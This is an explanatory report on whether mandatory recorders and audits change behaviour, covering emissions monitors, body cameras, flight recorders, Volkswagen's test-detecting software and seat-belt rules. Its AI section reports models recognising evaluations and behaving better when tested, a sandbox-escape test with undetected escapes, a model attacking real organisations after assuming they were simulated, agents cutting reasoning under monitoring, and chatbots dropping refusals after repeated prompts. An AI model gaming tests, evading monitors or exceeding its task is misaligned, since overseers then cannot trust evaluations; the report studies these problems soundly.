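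The data also had large gaps. Mallya and colleagues examined 691 chimneys in the six states that let the public download a year of readings. Guidelines call for data from 85% of hours, and only about a quarter of the chimneys reached that in 2020. The regulator can order a plant to stop operating over a gap of more than 72 hours, and all but 37 chimneys had at least one. Some gaps must come from plants that had shut down, which the researchers could not exclude because they had no record of operating hours. Regulators have this problem too, because the data look the same whether a monitor is broken or a factory is idle.

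### Body-worn cameras

Police officers, unlike factory owners, usually operate their own recorders. Many departments have bought body-worn cameras partly to reduce the use of force, expecting both officers and suspects to behave better on video. In an early trial in Rialto, California, a department with 54 frontline officers used cameras on randomly chosen shifts and had about half as many uses of force on those shifts as on others. Researchers then ran trials of the same design at ten sites, with 2,122 officers and 4,915 shifts. On average, the cameras had no effect on force, but the results varied widely between sites.

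The instructions for these trials left officers little choice. On camera shifts, they had to record every encounter from the moment they got out of the car until the situation was stable or the suspect was in custody, and to tell people about the camera. On other shifts, they were not allowed to carry cameras. Many officers did not follow these instructions, so Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016), in *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras*, grouped the sites by compliance. The table compares uses of force per arrest on camera shifts and other shifts.

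| What officers did | Sites | Force on camera shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the instructions on all shifts | 3 | 37% lower |
| Left cameras behind when told to, but chose when to record on camera shifts | 3 | 71% higher |
| Used their own discretion on all shifts | 4 | No clear difference |

These figures suggest that a camera helps when officers must record but does harm when officers can choose whether to record. Ariel and colleagues think officers may switch the camera on when an encounter is already turning violent, which may provoke the suspect further. They recommend recording every encounter from the start.

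But these trials randomized only which shifts had cameras, not how closely departments complied. Within each site, the camera shifts and the other shifts should have been alike except for the camera, so a difference between them is good evidence of the camera's effect there. Departments in different rows of the table may differ in more than compliance. A department that gets its officers to follow instructions may also have stricter sergeants who watch the footage. Force might then fall because the sergeants were watching, and it might have fallen just as much if officers had kept some discretion.

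The groups are also small. Two of the three compliant sites had only 22 and 23 officers, and the third accounted for more than 80% of the group's arrests. Ariel and colleagues set their criteria for compliance in advance, which limited their freedom to choose groups that gave a favourable result. But they sorted the sites after they knew that force had risen at some and fallen at others. When results vary this much across ten sites, putting a few in the wrong group could change the findings.

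The recorded rate of force per arrest could be misleading. Officers report their own uses of force, and may report them more fully when they know there is a video. Cameras may also change the number of arrests. Ariel and colleagues describe a trial in Mesa, Arizona, in which officers without cameras were more likely to make arrests. Suppose officers use force 10 times in 100 arrests. If cameras reduced arrests to 80 and officers still used force 10 times, the rate per arrest would rise from 10% to 12.5%.

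A better test would randomly assign the recording rule, so that some officers had to record every encounter and others could choose. Later trials have mostly compared officers with cameras to officers without. In Washington, DC, the city's research team, The Lab @ DC, estimated that 1,000 officers with cameras would report 74 more uses of force a year than 1,000 without them, with a plausible range from 97 fewer to 244 more. The team concluded that the cameras had no detectable effect. Washington's policy required officers to record from the start of a call, so the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that limiting officers' discretion over recording is enough to change their behaviour.

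The result may be wrong for a reason similar to EPIC's in Surat. Officers without cameras often worked beside officers who had them, so they may have behaved better too. The Association for Psychological Science's *DC Government Study Finds Body-Worn Cameras Have No Effect* mentions this possibility and notes that the data left out any force officers did not report. The Lab @ DC adds on its site that cameras may affect too few incidents to show up in an average.

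Other results are mixed. In a Las Vegas trial published in 2018 by Anthony Braga and colleagues, officers with cameras had fewer complaints and reports of force. In a 2020 review of 30 studies, Cynthia Lum and colleagues found no consistent effect on force. They thought limiting officers' discretion over recording might reduce force but that the idea needed more testing, which still seems about right.

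### Flight recorders

Airliners carry two recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, speed and the positions of the controls. The cockpit voice recorder stores radio calls, the pilots' conversation and other sounds, including warnings, engine noise and the click of a switch. Both start automatically. Nobody listens to the voice recording in normal service, but investigators do after an accident or serious incident.

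US law bars the NTSB from publishing the audio from cockpit voice recorders, and bars the FAA from using the recordings to fine a pilot or take away a licence. These limits reduce any deterrent effect, but they are part of the reason pilots accept the recorders. Investigators mainly want to know what the crew saw, understood and decided, so that later crews can avoid the same mistake. A recorder can therefore be worth having even if its presence doesn't change how pilots fly.

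A mandatory recorder is useful only if the recording survives. US rules long required a cockpit voice recorder to keep only the last two hours of sound, recording over anything older. In a crash, the recorder normally loses power and those two hours remain. After a near miss, the aircraft lands safely and the recorder keeps running until someone cuts its power, so the crew lose the evidence if they do nothing.

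In July 2017, an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway and descended to 100 feet, passing over two waiting airliners. By the time the airline's managers understood how serious this was, the cockpit voice recorder had overwritten the audio, so the NTSB could not establish what the pilots had said to each other or how tired they sounded. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) cites 14 cases of overwritten audio between 2003 and 2018, and at least 14 more investigations hampered by the same problem by January 2024.

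The 2026 rule raises the minimum recording length to 25 hours. On an aircraft with its power on for 16 hours a day, the recording would cover about the last day and a half, usually long enough for someone to realise that the recording matters. The change is cheap, at no more than about $5,200 extra per recorder by the FAA's estimate. The international standard and the European Union's rules already required 25 hours on large aircraft built after 1 January 2021. Pilots' unions have objected to longer recordings on privacy grounds, and a 25-hour recording does capture far more private conversation than a two-hour one.

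Congress set the deadlines for airliners, including those already in service. The FAA set later deadlines for other aircraft that must already carry a voice recorder. The FAA's August 2026 notice, *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, gives the current dates.

| Aircraft | 25-hour recorder required |
|---|---|
| New airliners | If built on or after 16 May 2025 |
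| Other new aircraft of 27,000 kg or more, with fewer than 30 seats | If built on or after 2 February 2027 |
| Other new aircraft below 27,000 kg | If built on or after 2 February 2029 |
| Airliners already in service | By 16 May 2030 |

A recorder that stores 25 hours still misses the end of a flight if it loses power before the crash. On 29 December 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737 landed with its wheels up at Muan in South Korea, ran off the runway and hit a concrete structure, killing 179 of the 181 people on board. Both recorders had stopped about four minutes before the impact, apparently because they lost electrical power, so investigators have no cockpit sound or flight data from the minutes they most need to understand. The remedy is a backup battery, which the FAA says the latest voice recorders have.

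Those minutes are almost certainly permanently lost, but the criminal inquiry has continued without them. In August 2026, South Korean police were seeking indictments of seven transport ministry officials (95.5 WSB, *South Korean police seek indictments of 7 transport ministry officials*, 2026).

### Reading the data before an accident

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, requires commercial operators of aeroplanes over 27,000 kg to carry recorders and to analyse data from routine flights. The second requirement is a use mandate, and the European Union has a similar one. The airline downloads the data, and software flags values outside set limits, such as a steep descent close to the ground. Analysts check the flagged events and look for patterns, for instance at one airport or on one type of aircraft. The airline can then change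 its training or procedures.

ICAO's standard requires these programmes to be non-punitive and to protect the source of the data. In many airlines, only a trusted intermediary, often a pilot, can find out who was flying and talk to the crew. Without this protection, pilots would have good reason to oppose the analysis.

The United States has kept its version voluntary. If the FAA approves an airline's Flight Operational Quality Assurance programme, it promises not to use the data for enforcement except in cases of crime or deliberate wrongdoing. Most large US airlines take part, so a mandate might not change much for their passengers, but the operators that stay out may have the most to learn.

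A recorder can hold evidence of an unsafe habit that nobody examines until after a crash. On 31 May 2014, the crew of a private Gulfstream jet in Bedford, Massachusetts, tried to take off without releasing the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still while an aircraft is parked. All seven people on board died. Pilots normally move the controls through their full range before takeoff, which would have revealed the problem. The NTSB found from data on the jet's previous 175 takeoffs that the pilots had skipped the full check before 98% of them. Anyone who had analysed a month of that data could have noticed the habit, but the international duty on commercial operators to analyse flight data did not apply to this private flight.

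This one striking case cannot show how often routine analysis prevents accidents. Most of the support for routine analysis comes from airlines' own experience and from investigations like this one. Nobody seems to have tested it in trials like those in Surat.

### What separates the cases

Six conditions seem to affect whether a mandatory recorder changes behaviour. The recorder runs automatically, and the people it records cannot switch it off, or at least lose something if they do. The record survives until someone needs it. Whoever reads it is independent of the people recorded. Some event or schedule prompts the reading, and the findings have consequences. The table leaves out independence, which needs more explanation.

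| Recorder | Automatic, no off switch? | Does the record survive? | When does someone read it? | What follows? | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surat monitors, first trial | Yes, though gaps cost little | Mostly | Every week | Warnings, possibly an inspection | None detected |
| Surat monitors, market | Yes, and gaps cost money | Mostly | Every 4–6 weeks | Buying permits or paying a fine | Emissions 20–30% lower |
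| Body-worn cameras | No, officers operate them | If the officer recorded | Mainly after a complaint or use of force | Possible discipline | Mixed, often none |
| Cockpit voice recorder | Yes, while it has power | For 2 hours, in future 25 | After an accident or serious incident | Safety recommendations | Unknown |
| Routine flight data | Yes | Yes | After ordinary flights | New training or procedures | Probably useful, but untested |

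The evidence is strongest for the last condition, a consequence. In both Surat trials, the monitors ran automatically and the regulator read the results regularly. The main difference in the second was that plants in the market paid for both high readings and missing ones. When one of these plants failed to send data, the regulator filled the gap with a high estimate, which became harsher as the gaps grew. Plants in the market sent data more reliably than the others throughout the trial. American power plants face a similar rule when their monitors fail.

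A recorder can change behaviour when the consequence is training rather than punishment. Airlines respond to flight data with training, and punishing pilots would probably make the data worse. Training works because airlines and pilots have their own strong reasons to avoid a crash. A factory owner in Surat loses little when the smoke is dirty, so advice alone would probably change little.

The same difference explains when someone independent needs to review the data. Airlines can analyse their own flights fairly well because they want to find the problem. But in 2017, the Gujarat regulator found that when factories arranged the calibration of their own monitors, the readings were consistently lower than manual inspections had suggested. After independent calibration, measured emissions were much higher. Police departments are in between, because they may want to stop misconduct but also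 have to defend themselves against lawsuits and bad publicity.

If officers can turn their cameras off, most misconduct can go unrecorded even when the overall recording rate is high. Suppose that officers have 1,000 encounters, 10 of which involve misconduct, and that they record 950. If 8 of the 50 unrecorded encounters involve misconduct, the cameras have captured only a fifth of it. A department that checks only the share of encounters on video would see 95% and conclude that its policy was working. It would do better to find out why each recording is missing, starting with encounters that led to an injury or a complaint.

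How long a recording must be kept depends on how quickly someone notices the event. A short recording is enough for a crash, which people notice at once. The Air Canada case needed a longer one because the airline was slow to see how serious the event was. In routine analysis, analysts read the data on a schedule, so nobody has to recognise a dangerous flight first. This takes more work, though software does most of the sorting.

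Even all six conditions may not be enough, because the people recorded must also be able to act differently. Surat's plants could, because they already owned equipment they were not fully using. A police officer who uses force in a few frightening seconds may not be thinking about a camera. Much of the force officers report may also be lawful and within policy, and a camera gives them no reason to avoid such force. This could explain Washington's result even if every camera was running and someone watched all the footage.

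## Does an audit mode show how a system behaves in ordinary use?

Recorders such as Surat's smoke monitors measure a system while people are using it. Regulators often rely instead on tests under set conditions, and assume that the product will work the same way afterwards. If a safeguard works during every inspection but weakens in service, the test results won't show it. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-documented case of this. Regulators who test AI systems now have a similar problem, although its causes are different.

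### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

In a US emissions test, the car stands on rollers in a laboratory, and a driver follows a published schedule of speeds while instruments analyse the exhaust. The schedule is the same for every car, so software can recognise it. EPA's notice of violation of 18 September 2015 listed the signals that Volkswagen's software used to detect the test: steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. On rollers the wheels turn while the steering wheel stays almost still, which rarely happens for long on a road.

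When the signals matched a test, the engine ran with full emissions controls. Otherwise it used a second calibration that weakened them. Some models had a trap that stored NOx, and others had SCR, the technology that power-plant owners left idle. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the NOx standard, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The standard was 0.07 grams per mile, so the highest emissions were about 2.8 grams per mile.

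In its 2017 plea agreement, Volkswagen admitted that it had also made its software better at recognizing emissions tests. Some cars had broken down, and engineers suspected that these cars had stayed in test mode on the road, which put extra strain on the exhaust system. The engineers added a function that used the steering angle to help detect tests, and the company installed it in cars already on the road through a software update in 2014.

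The research that exposed the company was meant to show European regulators that diesels could meet strict American limits. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned West Virginia University to fit three diesel cars with portable instruments and drive them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx standard and a Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in a California state laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly met the standard, which made it hard to blame the instruments or the driving.

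The university published these results in May 2014, but Volkswagen did not confess for another 16 months. It blamed technical faults and recalled the cars, but California's regulator retested them and still found high emissions. The agencies said they would not approve the 2016 models without an explanation. Volkswagen then admitted that the cars had a second calibration "intended to run only during certification testing", according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. Roughly 482,000 US cars were affected, according to Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing*. Volkswagen later put the worldwide total at about 11 million.

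The discrepancy was so large that three cars were enough to find it. The researchers had to measure the cars outside the laboratory, but didn't need to see any code.

### What the law counts as a defeat device

US and EU rules define a defeat device in similar terms. It is an element of design that senses temperature, speed or some other condition in order to change how the emissions controls work, and that makes those controls less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. Neither definition requires the software to recognise a test, so a device that weakens the controls on every cold day can qualify even if it works the same way in a laboratory.

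Both sets of rules also let a manufacturer reduce the controls where the official test already substantially covers the conditions, where the engine needs this to start, or where it protects the vehicle against damage or accident. Most of the legal argument has been about the last exception. In the United States, manufacturers must disclose any device that does this when they apply for approval, which Volkswagen did not do.

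In Europe the dispute centred on *thermal windows*. Many diesel engines send part of their exhaust back into the cylinders, which lowers the combustion temperature and reduces NOx. In cold weather this can leave deposits that clog parts of the engine, so manufacturers reduced the recirculation outside a range of temperatures, the thermal window. Volkswagen did this in the software update meant to remove its original defeat device. The updated cars recirculated exhaust fully only between 15 and 33°C and at altitudes below 1,000 metres.

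In July 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this was also a defeat device. The court limited the exception to immediate risks of damage or accident serious enough to endanger people while driving. It added that a device cannot qualify if it would have to operate for most of the year. That would rule out many thermal windows, because average temperatures in Germany and Austria are well below 15°C. The carmakers' engineering concern was reasonable, since owners may remove a control that clogs the engine. But if ordinary wear were enough of an excuse, manufacturers could weaken almost any control that is expensive to run.

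Regulators have also changed how they test. The EU began requiring new types of car to pass a test on real roads in September 2017, and extended this to all new cars two years later. On the road, cars could at first emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx, and later up to 1.43 times. The road test still has set ranges for temperature, altitude and driving style, so a manufacturer can design for them. A week after its notice to Volkswagen, EPA told carmakers that it would add tests in ordinary driving conditions, but declined to say what they would be.

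Courts were still dealing with the scandal ten years later. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison. That August the Court of Justice ruled that a carmaker cannot avoid compensating buyers by arguing that the authorities had approved its device or would have approved it. National courts may cap the compensation at 15% of the purchase price if the amount is still adequate.

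In January 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring criminal charges for tampering with vehicles' onboard diagnostic systems, although civil penalties remain available. This mainly benefits workshops and owners who disable controls after sale.

### Three kinds of audit mode for AI

An *audit mode* is a setting or interface that lets an inspector test a system or see its records. For AI systems, it usually takes one of three forms. A *test interface* lets the inspector send questions or tasks and collect the answers. *Access to records* covers logs, past conversations and the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A *special configuration* is a version of the system set up for inspectors, often with some safeguards turned off or extra permissions granted.

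| Audit mode | How the deployed product may differ |
|---|---|
| Test interface | It may have other default instructions, filters or tools, or be a later version |
| Access to records | The records may be incomplete, or the provider may have chosen which to share |
| Special configuration | Its safeguards are on, and it may have fewer permissions |

Most outside testers use an application programming interface (API), the connection through which software developers send requests to a model. The public usually uses the same model through an app, where the company adds its own instructions and filters. The tested version may also differ from the released one. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 and dated its observations to 23 September, about seven weeks before release. The developer, Anthropic, could also review and edit METR's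 summary before publication.

Access to records depends on what the provider keeps and finds. For its evaluation of the earlier Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of API access with the model's reasoning visible, but relied mainly on benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview supplied by Anthropic. A company acting in good faith can still miss relevant records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The search found three cases. Anthropic found a fourth while preparing material to share with METR, in a set of relevant transcripts that the search had missed.

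A special configuration can deliberately differ from the product. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model that Anthropic sells under two names. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. Testers of dangerous abilities usually switch such safeguards off to learn what the model could do if someone got past them. This is worth measuring, but it does not show how often the safeguards would stop an ordinary user.

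The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one such test on a version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. The task was to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what the model can reach. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts the model carried out succeeded without setting off an alert, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused the task, so undetected escapes made up at most about 16% of all runs.

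### The chatbot election tests

A dispute before the US midterm elections of November 2026 shows why the choice of interface matters. The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) commissioned a study of how seven AI services answer voters' questions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the study had collected 151,872 answers by late October. NPR covered the results in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three.

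Anthropic replied that IFPG had done part of its research through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG said it had separately compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. If so, the interface probably does not explain an error rate as high as one in three. But this was IFPG's internal comparison, and answers that are similar on average can still differ on particular questions. A test in which an outside group put the same questions to both interfaces on the same day would be more convincing.

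Meta and Google raised this objection in the 2024 election season, saying that their consumer chatbots would better reflect their work on accurate voting information than the APIs that testers had used, according to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*. The objection is fair if the testers claim to describe the chatbot. But the API results still matter, because other companies build apps on these APIs, and people who use those apps may get the less protected answers.

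A test can also differ from ordinary use by being too short. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that all five chatbots NPR tested at first declined to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, often including a remark that the user was in a hurry, four of them listed candidates to consider. An inspector who asked once would have recorded five refusals. OpenAI objected that the experiment set out to get a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. NPR used only a few invented voters in New York races, so its test shows that the refusals can fail but not how often they do.

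### Models that suspect a test

Even if the inspector tests exactly the same product the public uses, the model may notice clues that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning, 凤凰网 reports. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning after learning that a monitor was watching, so the problem affects access to records as well as tests.

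Anthropic's November 2026 account of Mythos 5.2 uses a stricter measure. Investigators examined the model's internal activity as well as its words, and counted cases where awareness of a test seemed to shape a particular choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, they found this in 43% of transcripts from automated audits, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The 43% could include cases where the model became more careful and cases where it took a risk because it thought nothing was real.

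Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within months. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, attributed the finding to Neo Research and named Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models.

A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially. A false description moved the rate in the opposite direction from a true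 one. The models that most often stated a wrong guess about a test's purpose had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

An outside experiment on Anthropic's models found that one model behaved better when told it was being tested, which is the kind of gap that worries regulators. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment. The finding may also fit Hsu and Arnesen's result, because the added line tells the model that it is being tested and also hints at what the test measures.

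A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). When UK AISI recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation.

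Newer models behaved better in these investigations, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Regulators had the same uncertainty about a Volkswagen that passed in the laboratory.

### How far the comparison with Volkswagen goes

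In both cases, a good test result may not carry over to ordinary use. Volkswagen's test results always made emissions look lower than they were on the road. But an inspector who finds that a model failed a test cannot assume that it would do as badly in service, and Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that it might do better.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote a switch and the company concealed it, but nobody appears to have written one into these AI models. The models seem to recognise tests using the same general ability they use to infer what a user wants from a few clues. Anthropic also publishes figures on the problem, and in its written principles it asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not Claude thinks it is being tested. Still, developers benefit when their models do well in tests, so they have a reason not to investigate flattering results too closely.

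The legal definitions would not transfer easily to AI either, because a habit that a model picks up in training is not clearly an element of design, and no one gave it a purpose. A rule with the same wording might apply to a developer that deliberately trained a model to recognise known tests, but it would probably not apply to a model that picked up the habit by accident. A limit on how much a model's behaviour can differ between tests and ordinary use would cover both cases, if someone could measure the difference.

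### Sampling, unannounced tests and proof of version

Sampling live use is the closest equivalent to putting instruments in a car. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% users asked Claude whom or what to vote for. These figures show what people ask, but not whether the answers were right. Anthropic also drew the sample and did the analysis, so a regulator would need to choose the sample itself or check how the provider chose it.

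Detecting rare failures requires large samples. If a system fails in a share *f* of conversations, the chance that *n* randomly chosen conversations include no failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *n* is 3/*f*. To be reasonably confident that failures are rarer than one in 10,000, an inspector would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure, and would have to recognise any failure among them. Anthropic's sample is large enough for that across all topics. But even if every conversation in it were American, only about 1,275 would concern elections, enough to rule out a failure rate above roughly one in 425 with the same confidence. Reading more conversations would help, but it would intrude further on users' privacy.

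Unannounced tests avoid some of these problems because the inspector writes the questions and knows the right answers. The inspector can open ordinary accounts and use the public app without asking the company. This matters where formal testing is voluntary. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released the model in September 2026 without submitting it to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute.

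A model may recognise an artificial test question from its wording, even if the company does not know about the test. Inspectors could make this less likely by basing their questions on real conversations. Some tests are also unsuitable for a live product. For example, a test of whether a model will attack a computer network should not use a real network, and UK AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

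An inspector may also want proof that the version on the market is the one that passed. A *cryptographic hash*, a short code calculated from a file, can help because changing the file almost certainly changes the code. The inspector records the model's hash during the audit, and secure hardware on the company's servers can later confirm that the same file is running. The hash has to cover the default instructions, filters and tools as well as the model. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so a hash of that model alone could not distinguish the version with strong safeguards from the version without them. Companies change these parts often, and each change would require a new audit unless a rule exempted changes too small to matter.

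Proof of version is useful against a company that submits one product and sells another. It would not have exposed Volkswagen, because the cars that passed in the laboratory ran the same software as the cars on the road. It also would not reveal a model that behaves differently when its inputs look like a test, since the same model file runs in both settings.

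## What happens when the law makes people use a safety feature?

A safeguard can work as well as it did in testing and still do no good because people don't use it. American seat belts had this problem in the late 1960s. Over the next two decades, regulators tried a buzzer, a device that kept the car from starting, belts that fastened themselves and, finally, fines for not wearing them.

### From belts in cars to belts on people

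From 1 January 1968, a federal standard required new cars to have lap belts and shoulder harnesses in the outer front seats, and lap belts in the other seats. It did not require anyone to wear them, and few people did. In cars from the 1968 to 1971 model years, 9–16% of drivers used only the lap belt and 1–6% used both the lap belt and the harness, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004).

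The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets these standards, preferred *passive restraints*, such as airbags, because they protect people without any action on their part. While passive restraints were delayed, NHTSA tried to get people to fasten their seat belts. From 1972, most new cars had a light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if someone in a front seat was unbelted. Drivers silenced the buzzer by tying a knot in the belt or leaving it buckled behind them.

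NHTSA's next device was the *ignition interlock*, which carmakers fitted to most 1974 models. The engine would start only if the driver sat down and then fastened the belt, so drivers could no longer get around the system by leaving the belt permanently buckled. NHTSA had done only one earlier study, in which rental-car drivers wore belts on 56% of trips with an interlock, about 50% with a buzzer and 23% with neither. But people rarely tamper with rental cars, and a third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car.

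The interlock at first worked much better than the buzzer. One study in six areas found 59% of drivers belted in 1974 models, which had the interlock, and 28% in 1973 models, which had the buzzer. NHTSA's survey of 19 cities found 67% and 28%. But the public hated the interlock, and in October 1974 Congress prohibited NHTSA from requiring one, or a buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. The replacement was a light and chime lasting four to eight seconds. At Phoenix airport, 13.1% of rental-car drivers with the new chime wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of those with no reminder.

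The interlock's effect faded even in cars built with one. Automotive Fleet reported that a government survey a few years later found only 29.2% of people in 1974 models wearing belts. The surveys may not be strictly comparable, but that probably doesn't explain such a large fall. The Transportation Research Board says many motorists disconnected or bypassed the device and so never formed the habit of wearing a belt.

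In 1984, New York passed the first state law requiring people to wear seat belts, and 42 states and the District of Columbia had such a law by 1992. The table lists the stages, with the latest figure from NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026).

| Legal design | Observed belt use |
|---|---|
| Belts required in cars | 9–16% lap belt only, 1–6% both belts (1968–71 models) |
| Buzzer of at least a minute | 28% (1973 models) |
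| Ignition interlock | 59% or 67% (1974 models) |
| Chime of up to eight seconds | 13.1% (rental cars in Phoenix) |
| First state belt-use law | 14% (1984) |
| Belt-use laws in most states | 62% (1992), 75% (2002) |
| Belt-use laws in every state but New Hampshire | 91.3% (2025) |

The surveys covered different places and groups, so only the large differences are informative. Other things also changed after 1984; for example, belts became more comfortable. Still, enforcement seems to matter. In 2002, belt use was 80% in states where police could stop a driver just for being unbelted, and 69% in other states. Belt use was also six percentage points higher in states with fines and court costs of at least $30 than in states with lower penalties. Drivers in states that choose strict laws may already be more willing to wear belts, so these gaps probably overstate the effect of strict laws somewhat.

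The people who still refuse are at unusually high risk. In 2024, 8.8% of front-seat occupants were unbelted, but they made up 39.7% of daytime deaths in those seats. Their death rate was therefore about

(39.7 / 8.8) ÷ (60.3 / 91.2) ≈ 6.8

times that of belted occupants. A belt reduces the risk of death by about 45% in a car and 60% in a light truck, which would explain a ratio of only 1.8 to 2.5. Most of the remaining difference presumably arises because unbelted people have more crashes, or worse ones. A use mandate that reaches 91% of people can therefore miss much of the danger.

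### The belt that fastened itself

After the interlock, NHTSA returned to passive restraints. A 1977 rule required them in all new cars by the 1984 model year and let manufacturers choose between airbags and automatic belts. NHTSA expected airbags in 60% of cars. By 1981, manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99%, and owners could detach most of these belts and leave them off. NHTSA dropped the rule. It argued that once an automatic belt was detached, people would have to choose to buckle it, as with an ordinary belt. It could therefore no longer predict a significant increase in use to justify the cost of about $1 billion. It also feared that an expensive failure would turn the public against later safety rules.

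Insurers sued, and the case reached the US Supreme Court as *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The Court held that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily, which in administrative law means it had not given an adequate reason for its decision. According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the agency could reconsider the matter but could not drop the rule on the explanation it had given.

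All nine justices agreed that NHTSA should have considered requiring airbags. If manufacturers were going to satisfy the rule with belts that might not work, the agency could have removed that option and kept the rest of the rule.

The Court divided five to four on the belts. The majority thought NHTSA had overlooked a difference between ordinary belts and detachable automatic ones: a person who does nothing is unprotected with an ordinary belt but stays protected with an automatic one until somebody detaches it. NHTSA's own studies had found that inertia was one reason for low belt use, and with automatic belts inertia would favour use. The majority expected the largest gain among people who wore belts only sometimes, since they had no firm objection and often just forgot. The four justices who dissented on this point thought NHTSA had adequately explained its doubts.

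A new rule in 1984 again allowed detachable belts, so the majority's prediction could soon be checked against what drivers did. Most surveys found higher belt use in cars with automatic belts, although state laws were spreading in the same years and must explain part of the rise. The way people used particular designs gives less support to the inertia argument. General Motors attached one design to the door so that people could get in and out with it fastened, but they almost always unlatched it and used it as an ordinary belt. In other cars, a motor moved the shoulder belt into place, but occupants had to fasten the lap belt themselves. Those who forgot could slide under the shoulder belt in a crash.

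Manufacturers eventually switched to airbags with ordinary belts, and Congress made airbags compulsory. The conflict also changed NHTSA. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, 2017) describes how public anger and defeats in court pushed the agency away from forcing new technology and towards recalling defective cars. When it returned to making rules, it mostly required features that carmakers were already installing. Mashaw and Harfst think deferring to the industry's timetable on airbags may have led to more deaths.

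### Features that switch themselves back on

Many newer safety features are *default-on*, meaning they are active unless someone switches them off. One example is intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which reads speed-limit signs with a camera, usually checks them against a digital map, and warns the driver or slows the car when it exceeds the limit. The European Union has required ISA in new models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. Drivers can switch it off, but it comes back on every time the car starts, as Wood (2024) explains in *New EU safety regulations mandate the use of ADAS*. If the system slows the car, the driver can override it by pressing the accelerator.

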